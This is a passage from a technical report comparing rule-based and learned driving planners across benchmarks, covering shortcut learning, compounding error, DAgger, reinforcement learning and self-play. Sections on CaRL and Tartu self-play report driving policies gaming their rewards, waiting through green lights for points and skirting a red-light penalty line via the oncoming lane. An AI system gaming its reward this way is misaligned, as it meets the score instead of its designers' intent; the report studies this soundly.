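Adding a rule to handle a new situation can cause other failures. Hallgarten and colleagues tested the Intelligent Driver Model with an added lane-change rule called MOBIL. The share of lane-change scenes in which the car reached the correct lane rose from zero to 52%, but the share without a collision fell from 100% to 80%. In medium traffic, the score dropped from 61 to 21. Some of the crashes happened because the planner wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake. Each new rule can interact with every existing one, and a system of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs.

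The strongest argument for rules is probably that a general formula covers objects its author never thought of. A following-distance rule works behind any vehicle, including one that did not exist when the engineer wrote the code. Formal safety rules such as RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) also rely on distances and speeds. However, the system must still detect the object and estimate how it is moving. PDM-Closed's interPlan score fell from 42 to 31 when *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) ran it without any forecast of other road users.

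### Rules about objects and rules about space

The first premise contrasts learned policies with rules written for foreseen cases, and some rules do depend on a list of such cases. Autoware, for instance, has a list of approved object types, and the car waits if an object in its lane is not on the list. A rule that checks whether space is occupied does not depend on such a list.

Look compared the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, with sixteen textbook planning methods. He kept UniAD's learned perception unchanged and replaced only its planner with each method in turn. He tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from real drives and inserts extra cars. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. The best method uses a spatial rule that marks the area around most stationary vehicles as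 blocked. It then searches for a drivable path through the remaining space and optimises the car's movement along it. It hit the inserted stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner.

Both planners had the same imperfect picture of the road, so better perception cannot explain the difference. But HUGSIM inserts only cars, and a planner can't mark space as blocked if the perception model doesn't detect the object in it. The simulator also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to go around a car than it would be beside a solid line. The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards the test car, because the forecasts it relied on did not include the turn.

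Rules tied to named objects are therefore one source of weakness, but they don't explain most of PDM-Closed's failures on interPlan. It detected the obstacles but had no manoeuvre for getting past them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many "hard" benchmark scenes are geometric problems, which better rules can solve.

They doubt that better rules can handle scenes that depend on social norms or unclear rights of way. At the rolling road block, for example, a general rule for overtaking slow vehicles would send the car past the police, and better detection of free space would make this mistake more likely. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested collision-prone scenes separately from those where the car had to interpret the situation, such as by deciding how to respond to a horn. In the collision-prone scenes, PDM-Closed scored 0.644 and the learned Diffusion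 Planner 0.373. In the scenes requiring interpretation, the Intelligent Driver Model scored only 0.353. Advice from a language model raised that to 0.389, but more cautious advice lowered it to 0.309 because the car made too little progress.

On this evidence, the first premise is too broad. When a situation is new because of how objects are arranged, good rules have matched or beaten learned planners, at least when given accurate object positions. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested a rule-based expert that had this information. Its performance fell by only 1.7% on new scenes, compared with an average of 16.3% for seven learned models, although they had extended its rules to cover those scenes.

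The comparison is fairer between planners whose designers had not prepared for the test scenes. PDM-Closed, which predates interPlan, scores 42 on it. PLUTO, a learned planner from the same year as interPlan, scores 48. The difference equals about five of the benchmark's 80 scenes.

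## How learned policies perform in unseen scenes

InterPlan tests planning without perception. Gerstenecker and colleagues released Fail2Drive in April 2026 to test complete policies in scenes missing from their training data. It runs in CARLA and consists of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road with the same traffic. One is a familiar scene, either an ordinary drive or a standard CARLA situation on which research models usually train. The other changes one thing, such as putting a deer in place of a crossing pedestrian or blocking a clear road with hay bales. The changed routes cover 17 new types of scene.

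Pairing the routes helps identify the cause of a failure. If a policy crashes at a difficult junction in a new scene, the junction itself may be the cause. If the policy gets through the same junction on the familiar route, the change in scene probably caused the crash.

### Scores on familiar and new routes

Fail2Drive uses two scores. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for infractions such as collisions. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes without an infraction. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, makes exceptions only for driving too slowly and for straying outside the route's lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean:

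HM = 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate stays close to the lower of the two, and it is zero whenever the success rate is zero. SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives with one front-facing camera, had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3% on the familiar routes, for a harmonic mean of 80.9. On the new routes it had 71.7 and 55.0%, for a harmonic mean of 62.2, a drop of 18.7 points, or 23.1%.

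All seven learned models did worse on the new routes. Their success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their scores on familiar routes, or about 15 percentage points. The largest fall was 31.8%, for PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. It had the best results of the seven on familiar routes, but on the new ones it did worse than TransFuser++, which has to detect objects with a camera and lidar. Errors in perception therefore can't fully explain the declines.

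Gerstenecker and colleagues also sorted the scenes into four categories and compared the four models that did best on familiar routes: PlanT 2.0, TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD, which uses six cameras. The last column of the table averages these four models' harmonic means on the new routes. Results for the weaker models are harder to interpret. For example, UniAD's score for steering round obstacles rose by 84% on the new routes, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100.

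| What is new | Example | Average drop | Average score on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour required | Both lanes are blocked and the car has to wait | 53.6% | 39 |
| An obstacle to steer round | An unfamiliar object stands in the lane | 33.6% | 41 |
| Something to brake for | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% | 76 |
| Something to ignore | A construction site lies beside the road | 4.4% | 86 |

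The drops in the first two rows are not directly comparable. For most scenes that require new behaviour, the familiar route is an ordinary drive, and the models averaged about 86, so part of the 53.6% drop reflects the difference between an easy task and a hard one. The models were already poor at steering round obstacles from CARLA's standard set, averaging about 62, so their scores had less room to fall. On the new routes they did almost equally badly in both categories.

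### Shortcut learning

The construction scenes show most clearly what the models had learned. In standard CARLA, a construction site in the lane has a large warning sign and a row of cones, and the expert driver changes lanes to pass it. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed some of these objects and left the rest blocking the lane. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero, although it still received the exact position of the warning sign. Without the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. A score of zero means the model finished no route without an infraction. Each result is based on only a few routes, because the 100 new routes cover 17 types of scene.

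Imitation learning can easily produce this kind of shortcut. If the sign, the cones and the blocked lane always appear together, a network that responds only to the cones makes no more errors on the training data than one that correctly responds to the blocked lane. The two networks behave differently only in scenes where some of these cues appear without the others.

PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake, swerving to avoid a construction site in a neighbouring lane and a mailbox on the centre line when neither was in its way. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the mailbox stood where a cone would stand in a standard construction scene. A policy that had learned to check whether its path was blocked would have stayed in its lane both times.

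Other shortcuts were less obvious. HiP-AD was more likely to detect an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs, and both HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted better to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. In standard CARLA only emergency vehicles do this, so the models had probably learned to give way based on a vehicle's type, when they should have responded to its movement.

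Researchers had described a related problem, *causal confusion*, several years earlier. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine gave the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very accurately from the light. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the light gives it no signal to start braking for a pedestrian. Codevilla and colleagues found a similar effect in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). A stationary car in a recording is usually still stationary a moment later, so a policy can learn to apply no throttle at zero speed and then fail to set off after a red light.

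In both cases the misleading cue results from the driver's own actions, whereas the cones are part of the scene. Causal confusion can therefore cause failures on familiar roads. As with the cones, a policy can match recorded driving closely for the wrong reason, and more recordings of the same kind will not correct it.

### Stopping when there is no way past

In one type of Fail2Drive scene, lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds, and the car only has to stop and wait. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5%, and that of TransFuser++, which did best, fell by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed, and the car hit it.

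All four models scored about 100 on the roads without an obstacle, but zero when a wall blocked the same roads. In four of the five cases, the wall had a picture of a road printed on it. In one of these, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the picture and identified a car there. TransFuser++ also failed, even though it has lidar. A sensor that could detect the wall is of little use if the policy has never had to learn how to respond to such a measurement.

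The models also struggled with pedestrians walking along the lane ahead, where the car should follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo collided with them in 87% of cases. It planned to slow down, but its explanations often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. The training data included cars following other vehicles, but this skill did not transfer to pedestrians.

A likely reason for these failures is that CARLA's standard obstacles can always be passed, so the training data contains no example of a car waiting because it cannot get past. A policy that learns to drive from examples can still learn to stop, however. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a policy that also trains on situations its own driving leads to. This policy slows and stops at fully blocked roads, although that exact scene was absent from its training, and its success rate on the new Fail2Drive routes was 11 percentage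 points higher than SimLingo's.

Driving scores can conceal a failure to stop when the road is blocked. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed two parked cars on either side of a road and moved them closer together in steps until they blocked it. SimLingo drove into the cars in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, and had an average driving score of 52. TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 and scored 41. A car that pushes through completes more of the route, which can outweigh the collision penalty, but not always. BridgeDrive, a newer model, also never stopped and once pushed a parked car 55 metres, and it averaged only 36.

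Bulat and colleagues measured decision accuracy, which averages how often the car gets through a passable gap without contact and how often it stops when it should. A car that always stops scores 0.5. The best learned model, TFv6, scored 0.60, and BridgeDrive scored 0.26. The tests included left turns across a stream of oncoming cars, where the right decision was sometimes to wait for a larger gap. TFv6 waited in 6 of 29 such cases and BridgeDrive in 3, while the other learned models never waited. TFv6 had stopped at every closed gap between parked cars, so learning to stop for a solid obstacle does not seem to produce a general ability to wait.

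### The rule-based expert

The score of Fail2Drive's rule-based expert fell by only 1.7%, but the expert had true object positions and rules extended for these scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues also offer it as a way to check that a new scene can be solved, so its good result mainly confirms that these scenes can be solved.

Bulat and colleagues tested the same expert on their own scenes. The expert avoids obstacles by shifting its route according to a script. The script covers only obstacles registered in the software, a familiar weakness of rules tied to a list of objects. When a vending machine stuck out between 0.49 and 0.68 metres into the lane, the expert hit it in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass. The expert could not take part in a test with street barriers because it did not register them.

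Two policies trained on the expert's demonstrations, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, also failed at the vending machine, hitting it in every run. So did SimLingo, which *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists as trained on an expert from the same family. HiP-AD learned from a different expert and passed the machine cleanly in 20 of 36 runs. A policy that copies a rule-based driver may also copy the gaps in its rules. However, one comparison cannot prove that the choice of expert made the difference, and TransFuser++, which shares SimLingo's expert, passed cleanly in 8 runs and mostly did not try to pass.

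The expert's overall decision accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for TFv6. The two uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and TFv6 had to detect the obstacles itself. Even with perfect information about the traffic, the expert waited in only 13 of the 29 cases where it should have.

### Newer models and added skills

Learned policies improved quickly on familiar scenes during 2026. Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark whose scoring Fail2Drive follows, tests 44 standard types of situation. Ling and colleagues report success rates on it of 16% for UniAD and 76% for their own model. *LEAD* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving score of 95 for TFv6.

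*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BridgeDrive succeeds on 95% of familiar Fail2Drive routes and 75% of new ones. TransFuser++, the best of the original seven models on the new routes, succeeded on 61%. BridgeDrive is better at driving in general, but its success rate still falls by a relative 21% on new routes, close to the earlier average of 22.8%.

Huang and colleagues found that adding other software to a learned policy helped more. Their system leaves the trained model unchanged and adds "skills", such as planning a path round an obstruction or choosing when to enter a stream of traffic. A vision-language model proposes a skill for the scene, and the skill can control the speed while the learned policy steers. With these additions, BridgeDrive succeeded on 94% of the new routes. Huang and colleagues had revised the skills using 68 of the 200 Fail2Drive routes,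 so this figure partly reflects preparation for the test. An earlier version of the system, which they had not adapted to Fail2Drive, still raised SimLingo's success rate from 67% to 80% across all the routes.

Huang and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, on 62 Bench2Drive routes that included 18 on which the learned model, AutoMoT, did badly. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39. Adding extra perception and a safety filter raised this to 41, and the full system with skills reached 60. When they kept the skills but replaced AutoMoT with a written path planner, the system succeeded on only 27. The learned policy therefore supplied something that this planner could not, though a stronger planner might have done better. The safety filter added little by itself, presumably because blocking a bad command does not give the car a way to complete the manoeuvre.

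### Rare scenes from real roads

CARLA's standard set of obstacles is small, so a policy trained there may rely on shortcuts that more varied real driving data would discourage. For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 long-tail segments of real driving, each 20 seconds long with images from eight cameras. The scenes include flocks of birds, flooded roads, furniture in the lane and people in uniform directing traffic.

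Xu and colleagues provide 2,037 of the segments for training, so a model can be trained on rare situations, such as construction zones and loose animals, before it is tested on other examples of the same kinds. Some cities appear only in the test set, so the test partly measures transfer to new places, but the overall score combines results from these cities with results from familiar ones.

The test compares a planned path with the judgement of human raters. For each scene, a rater finds the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths, and after automatic filtering the raters choose three, at least one of which has to be a good choice. They score each path from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a serious fault, such as reacting late, and one for a minor fault, such as braking unnecessarily.

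The tested model then plans the next five seconds, and the metric compares its plan with each of the three paths after three seconds and after five:

score = s · 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for the path, and m is the plan's distance from the path divided by the tolerance, either sideways or along the road, whichever ratio is larger. At 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances after three seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. They grow to 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds, and are half as large at very low speeds. At three seconds, a plan 1 metre to the side of a path rated 10 still gets 10, while a plan 1.2 metres to the side gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The metric uses the best match among the three paths, averages the scores at the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

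Because of that minimum, a plan that turns right where all three rated paths turn left still scores 4, so scores effectively range from 4 to 10. Poutine, a vision-language model, scored 7.99 in the 2025 results that Xu and colleagues report. Sun and colleagues claim the highest score since then, 8.06, for their own planner. A lightweight model without a language component scored 7.54, so the scores are close together. In a separate test of a simple baseline, training on the rare scenes raised the score only from 7.14 to 7.22.

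A score of 8 is limited evidence of good driving, because this open-loop test scores the car's plan without carrying it out. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) criticised such tests in *Bench2Drive* for not fully reflecting how a policy drives. The rater score improves on the older measure, average distance from a recorded driver's path, which penalises any safe alternative. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two measures. However, the rater score still rewards closeness to an approved path, and a plan less than a metre from a good path can hit a cyclist.

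Sun and colleagues asked annotators whether, in 151 scenes from the dataset, a model's plan introduced a danger or fault that was absent from the expert driver's path. The annotators found new problems in 65% of the plans from the team's rebuilt version of Poutine and 51% of those from RAP, another leading planner. Even among the plans with the highest rater scores, 40% had a new problem. Of the three planners tested, Poutine's plans were closest on average to the expert's path, but they had new problems in the most scenes.

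These percentages need careful interpretation because the annotators were told to flag every plausible risk, and the list of 32 possible problems includes poor-quality driving as well as danger. Problems in the collision category appeared in 17% of the scenes for Poutine and 9% for RAP, which are still high rates for scenes where the human driver's path did not have the same problem.

### New cities and new vehicles

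Companies that develop end-to-end systems often support their claims about generalisation with reports of successful moves to new places or vehicles. Waabi (2026) says that its software, trained to drive a Peterbilt lorry, drove a Volvo lorry with different sensors and controls without new data or further training. According to the company, the software drove the Volvo on highways and city streets without human intervention "since the very first mile". Wayve has similarly presented its software as able to adapt to new cities and countries with little local data.

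Both are company statements. Waabi's does not mention the distance driven, the failure rate, the conditions or any outside check. Even if the claim is right, a new lorry is a limited test, because it changes how the road looks to the sensors and how the vehicle responds to the controls but leaves the traffic and the correct decisions largely the same. A move to a new country is a harder test because signs, road layouts and driving habits change too, but most of the driving there is still ordinary, so a policy could pass both tests and still drive into a blocked road.

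### Which kinds of novelty learned policies handle

Learned policies cope best with *new appearance*, particularly when the right response is to brake. Three of the four stronger models on Fail2Drive were unaffected by snow or stickers on stop signs. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects, including a trampoline and a dog house, at the same distance into a wide road, leaving about 8 metres free. All five learned models passed 12 of the objects in every run. But when an unfamiliar object blocked the lane in Fail2Drive and the car had to steer round it, none of the four models scored above 23.

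According to the first premise of the argument, learning should have its greatest advantage when familiar objects appear in a *new arrangement*, but the results there are disappointing. The altered construction sites contained only objects the models had seen before, yet removing one of them could stop a model from changing lanes. Parking a familiar vehicle at an odd angle caused smaller failures. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often perceived such a vehicle as if it were in its usual orientation, but sometimes still got past it.

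Most of the policies failed at *new required behaviour*, although the results for RoG-DAgger and TFv6 suggest that better training can teach a car to stop at a blocked road. There is no comparable evidence on *new meaning*. Fail2Drive has no equivalent of the rolling road block. WOD-E2E includes emergency scenes and people directing traffic, but a single average score can't show how well a model interpreted them.

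Most of the detailed evidence comes from research models trained on a narrow, artificial set of scenes. A company with millions of miles of real driving data has far more varied examples, which should weaken many shortcuts. Few real construction sites have identical cones, for example. But variety helps only where the recordings include scenes in which the cue and the cause don't occur together. Recordings of competent human driving also contain very few examples of a car that has already started to go wrong.

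## Training a policy to recover from its own mistakes

A policy trained only on recordings of good drivers learns what to do in the positions those drivers reach. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the policy points it one degree too far to the right, it drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second. If the recorded drivers all kept within 30 centimetres of the middle of the lane, the car is outside the recorded positions after two seconds. The recordings don't show how to steer from there, so the next error will probably be larger and take the car further away. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It can happen on a familiar road in good weather, even if only the car's position is new.

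### How fast errors can grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on this damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a drive, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert. The drive has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses one action at each step. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert's driving leads to. A developer can estimate ε from recordings alone, with an open-loop test.

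With ε = 0.001 and T = 600, which is one minute of driving at ten decisions a second, the expected extra cost would be Tε = 0.6 if each mistake caused one bad step and had no further effect. The bound for plain imitation is T²ε = 600 × 600 × 0.001 = 360, more than half of the largest possible cost.

A policy can reach this worst-case bound. If it goes wrong 60% of the time at the first step and never makes a mistake later in the situations the expert visits, its average error rate is still 0.001. If the first mistake ruins the whole drive, the expected cost is 0.6 × 600 = 360. If the same error rate is spread evenly over the minute and the policy never recovers from its first mistake, the expected cost is about 149. Most real mistakes are less serious, because a car that drifts slightly usually stays on the road. A policy with an error rate of one in a thousand on recordings may therefore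 drive well, very badly or anywhere in between. For drives longer than 1,000 steps, T²ε exceeds the largest possible cost, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's bound is loose because ε covers only the expert's situations. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects examples from the learner's situations as well:

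1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives. The expert may take over for some of the steps, so that a poor early policy does not spend all its time in hopeless positions.
3. For every situation on that drive, the expert gives the action it would have taken.
4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
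5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If a policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that its own driving leads to, its cost has a different limit:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε = 0.001 and T = 600, the extra cost is at most 0.6u. If the expert needs two seconds, or 20 steps, to bring a drifting car back to the middle of the lane, u is about 20 and the limit is about 12. If one wrong action can cause a crash that ruins all the remaining steps, u is 600 and the limit is 360 again. DAgger's advantage is therefore greatest for mistakes that a good driver could still correct.

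Using the same ε in both formulas favours DAgger, because an error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve in the varied positions a learner gets into than on an expert's recordings. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which deep networks do not have. Its bound also includes an added constant that does not depend on T. For the cars in this report, the bound explains why DAgger should help but does not guarantee the performance of any particular policy.

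Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, using a track that floats in space and that the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned it from the game's images. With plain imitation, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about one lap each, and it never fell after 15 rounds. In a second game, a character trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and its recordings never included a character right next to an obstacle.

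On a real road, step 2 requires letting a half-trained policy make mistakes among other traffic. Step 3 requires a person to give the correct steering for a car that does not respond to their input, in positions they would never have got into themselves. Their steering labels are likely to be less reliable in these positions than their steering when they drive.

In a simulator, a rule-based expert can supply the labels quickly and safely, but the policy may copy the gaps in the expert's rules. An expert with perfect information may also brake for a pedestrian hidden from the learner's camera, which teaches the policy to brake for no visible reason.

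### Making mistakes on purpose

Researchers at Waymo avoided the need for new labels by altering recordings of expert driving. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, the route, the traffic lights and the surrounding objects instead of camera images, and it produced a path for the next few seconds. When trained by imitation alone, it got stuck behind or hit a vehicle parked at the side of a narrow street when it could have edged past.

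To create examples of recovery, Bansal and colleagues kept the start and end of a recorded path fixed and moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction. They also changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth curve through the three points. The second half of this curve shows a car returning from a bad position to the recorded path. They discarded curves too sharp to drive and gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

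The team deliberately kept the altered paths that ran into other vehicles or off the road. The recordings contained no collisions, so they gave the network no direct information about what to avoid. An extra term in the training loss penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and another object, and the altered paths created situations in which this penalty applied.

Bansal and colleagues also dealt with a form of causal confusion. The network received the car's recent movement as an input, so it could learn to stop because the car was already slowing down rather than because there was a stop sign. They removed the record of past movement from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use the sign. Their final model drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

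This method is cheap and safe, but it covers only the mistakes that engineers choose to simulate. Shifting a path by half a metre teaches a car to return to its lane. It helps little when a car has pulled out too early at a junction, because the right response depends on what the other drivers do next, and a recording shows only how they responded to the original car.

### Adding a score for good driving

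Reinforcement learning removes the need for an expert label in each new position, because a score takes its place. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation by training a policy to maximise

E[Σ γᵗR] + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

The left-hand term is the expected total reward R in simulation, discounted by γ so that later rewards count for less. The right-hand term, weighted by λ, grows as the policy assigns more probability to the expert's action a in a recorded situation s. Both terms guide the policy in situations that resemble the recordings, but elsewhere it has to rely mainly on the reward.

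The reward could be simple because imitation supplied most of the driving style. It was zero unless the car came within a metre of another object or the edge of the road, and within that distance it became more negative as the car got closer. Lu and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second scenes. They used a separate model to rank the scenes by how likely Waymo's planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

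| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation, the best method that used only imitation. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped out of a double-parked car. The imitation policy hit the pedestrian, while the combined policy had left enough room. Over all scenes, however, the combined policy failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation, though the difference was within the spread between training runs. It also covered less of the route. A policy that receives no reward for progress can reduce its risk by travelling less far.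 Adding a small reward for progress made the car go much further with little loss of safety.

The other road users in these tests only repeated their recorded movements. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Training on such scenes can teach a policy to avoid dangers that exist only in the simulator.

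### When the score teaches the wrong thing

A reward covers only what its designers include, and a policy can find ways to score well that they did not foresee. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from a popular CARLA reward that adds up points for speed, position and direction. The car gets points at every moment for driving at a "desired" speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to wait through the green and keep collecting points at the next red.

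Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward for completing the route:

r = ΔRC · p₁ · p₂ · … − K

ΔRC is the percentage of the route the car completes in one step. Each factor p equals 1 unless the car is breaking a soft limit, such as the speed limit, which lowers it. A collision or other major infraction ends the drive, so the car earns no more points, and K subtracts another point for a collision or for running a red light. Since a route has only 100 points to collect, the car gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

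This reward gives the policy fewer hints about how to drive, and with the usual amount of simulated driving per training update, it scored 21 out of 100, against 34 for the old reward. When the team quadrupled that amount, which is useful for training on many simulators at once, the old reward's score fell to 2 and the new one's rose to 38. A slightly revised version's score rose from 31 to 64 when total training increased from 10 million to 300 million steps. On the same CARLA routes, a planner trained by imitation scored 62, and the rule-based planner it imitated, which had advance information about the type of test situation that would occur, scored 73.

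On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, CaRL scored 91.3 when other cars repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted. Diffusion Planner, which was trained by imitation, fell from 89.6 to 82.7. This is the pattern expected from compounding error, because reactive traffic takes an imitator further from the recordings it learned from. PDM-Closed still scored highest in reactive traffic, at 92.1. The comparison is strong evidence that closed-loop training improves ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar places, because the benchmark rules allowed training in the test towns.

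### Self-play

In *self-play*, a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained GIGAFLOW this way at Apple, using no human driving data. One network controls up to 150 simulated road users on each map, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each has its own destination and random weights for the parts of the reward, such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. None receives the others' destinations or weights, so the policy has to cope without knowing its neighbours' intentions.

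Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Most of this driving was uneventful and added little to training, so the software discarded up to 80% of the examples and kept those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Some skills appeared late. In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one beside an obstruction, the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

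Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy beat the best earlier planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator built on Waymo's recorded traffic) without training on any of these benchmarks. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and they judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault. When the policy controlled all the traffic, it drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. American drivers have one police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres, but the comparison is weak evidence about real roads, because every other road user in the simulation was also a copy of the policy with its settings adjusted for safety.

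In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built a system similar to GIGAFLOW and trained its policy on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it. Their better-driving network scored 29 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their network was about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had far less training, and CARLA counts some red-light violations differently from the training simulator, so the gap doesn't show that GIGAFLOW's results are wrong.

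The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to run the red light without a penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, and the cars stopped for only 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk.

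The reward also had no term for giving way at junctions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. None led to a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome only once. The copies of the policy driving the two cars had learned to avoid each other in a way that was safe between them but contrary to traffic law. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

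Other researchers have raised the same concern. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), self-play often overfits to the model's own patterns of behaviour, and GIGAFLOW's varied reward weights reduce the problem. *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for resembling a separate model of human driving, because policies that only maximise a score may fail to coordinate safely with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also use a small amount of recorded human driving. Human data seems hard to do without where the right action depends on a shared convention. Sisask and colleagues, for example, had not found a general way to compute whether a car had given way at a line, which a reward for giving way would need.

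### From boxes to camera images

These reinforcement-learning policies receive a simplified picture of the road, which usually includes the true positions of other vehicles. An end-to-end or vision-language-action model works from camera images, which take much longer to simulate. Developers therefore usually train such a model by imitation first, then use reinforcement learning in a stage called *post-training*.

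*Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes how General Motors divides the work between two models. The first, a teacher, learns by reinforcement learning in "Boxworld", a simulator that keeps the positions and speeds of vehicles but leaves out details such as puddles. It can simulate 1,000 kilometres of driving per second on one graphics processor. The engineers then run Boxworld alongside a simulator that produces realistic sensor data, and the teacher guides a student model meant for the car. This method, called *on-policy distillation*, closely resembles DAgger, with a trained policy in place of the human expert. A teacher trained in billions of unusual positions can label the student's mistakes more reliably than a person.

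According to Snyder, 30 minutes of distillation achieves as much as 12 hours of direct reinforcement learning. That figure measures training time, and the company gives no closed-loop crash or success rates for the student, so its account shows that the method is practical but not how much better the car drives. Snyder also considers it an open question how close a written reward can bring a car to human-like driving.

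Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says that reinforcement learning needs simulation in which other road users react, but that driving without a person in the car reveals situations that simulation may smooth over. Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim, since it has more such miles than most of its rivals. The Tartu results still support it, because when a car in those tests pulled out to pass another and met oncoming traffic controlled by CARLA, both vehicles stopped and neither made room.

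### Recovery and new kinds of scene

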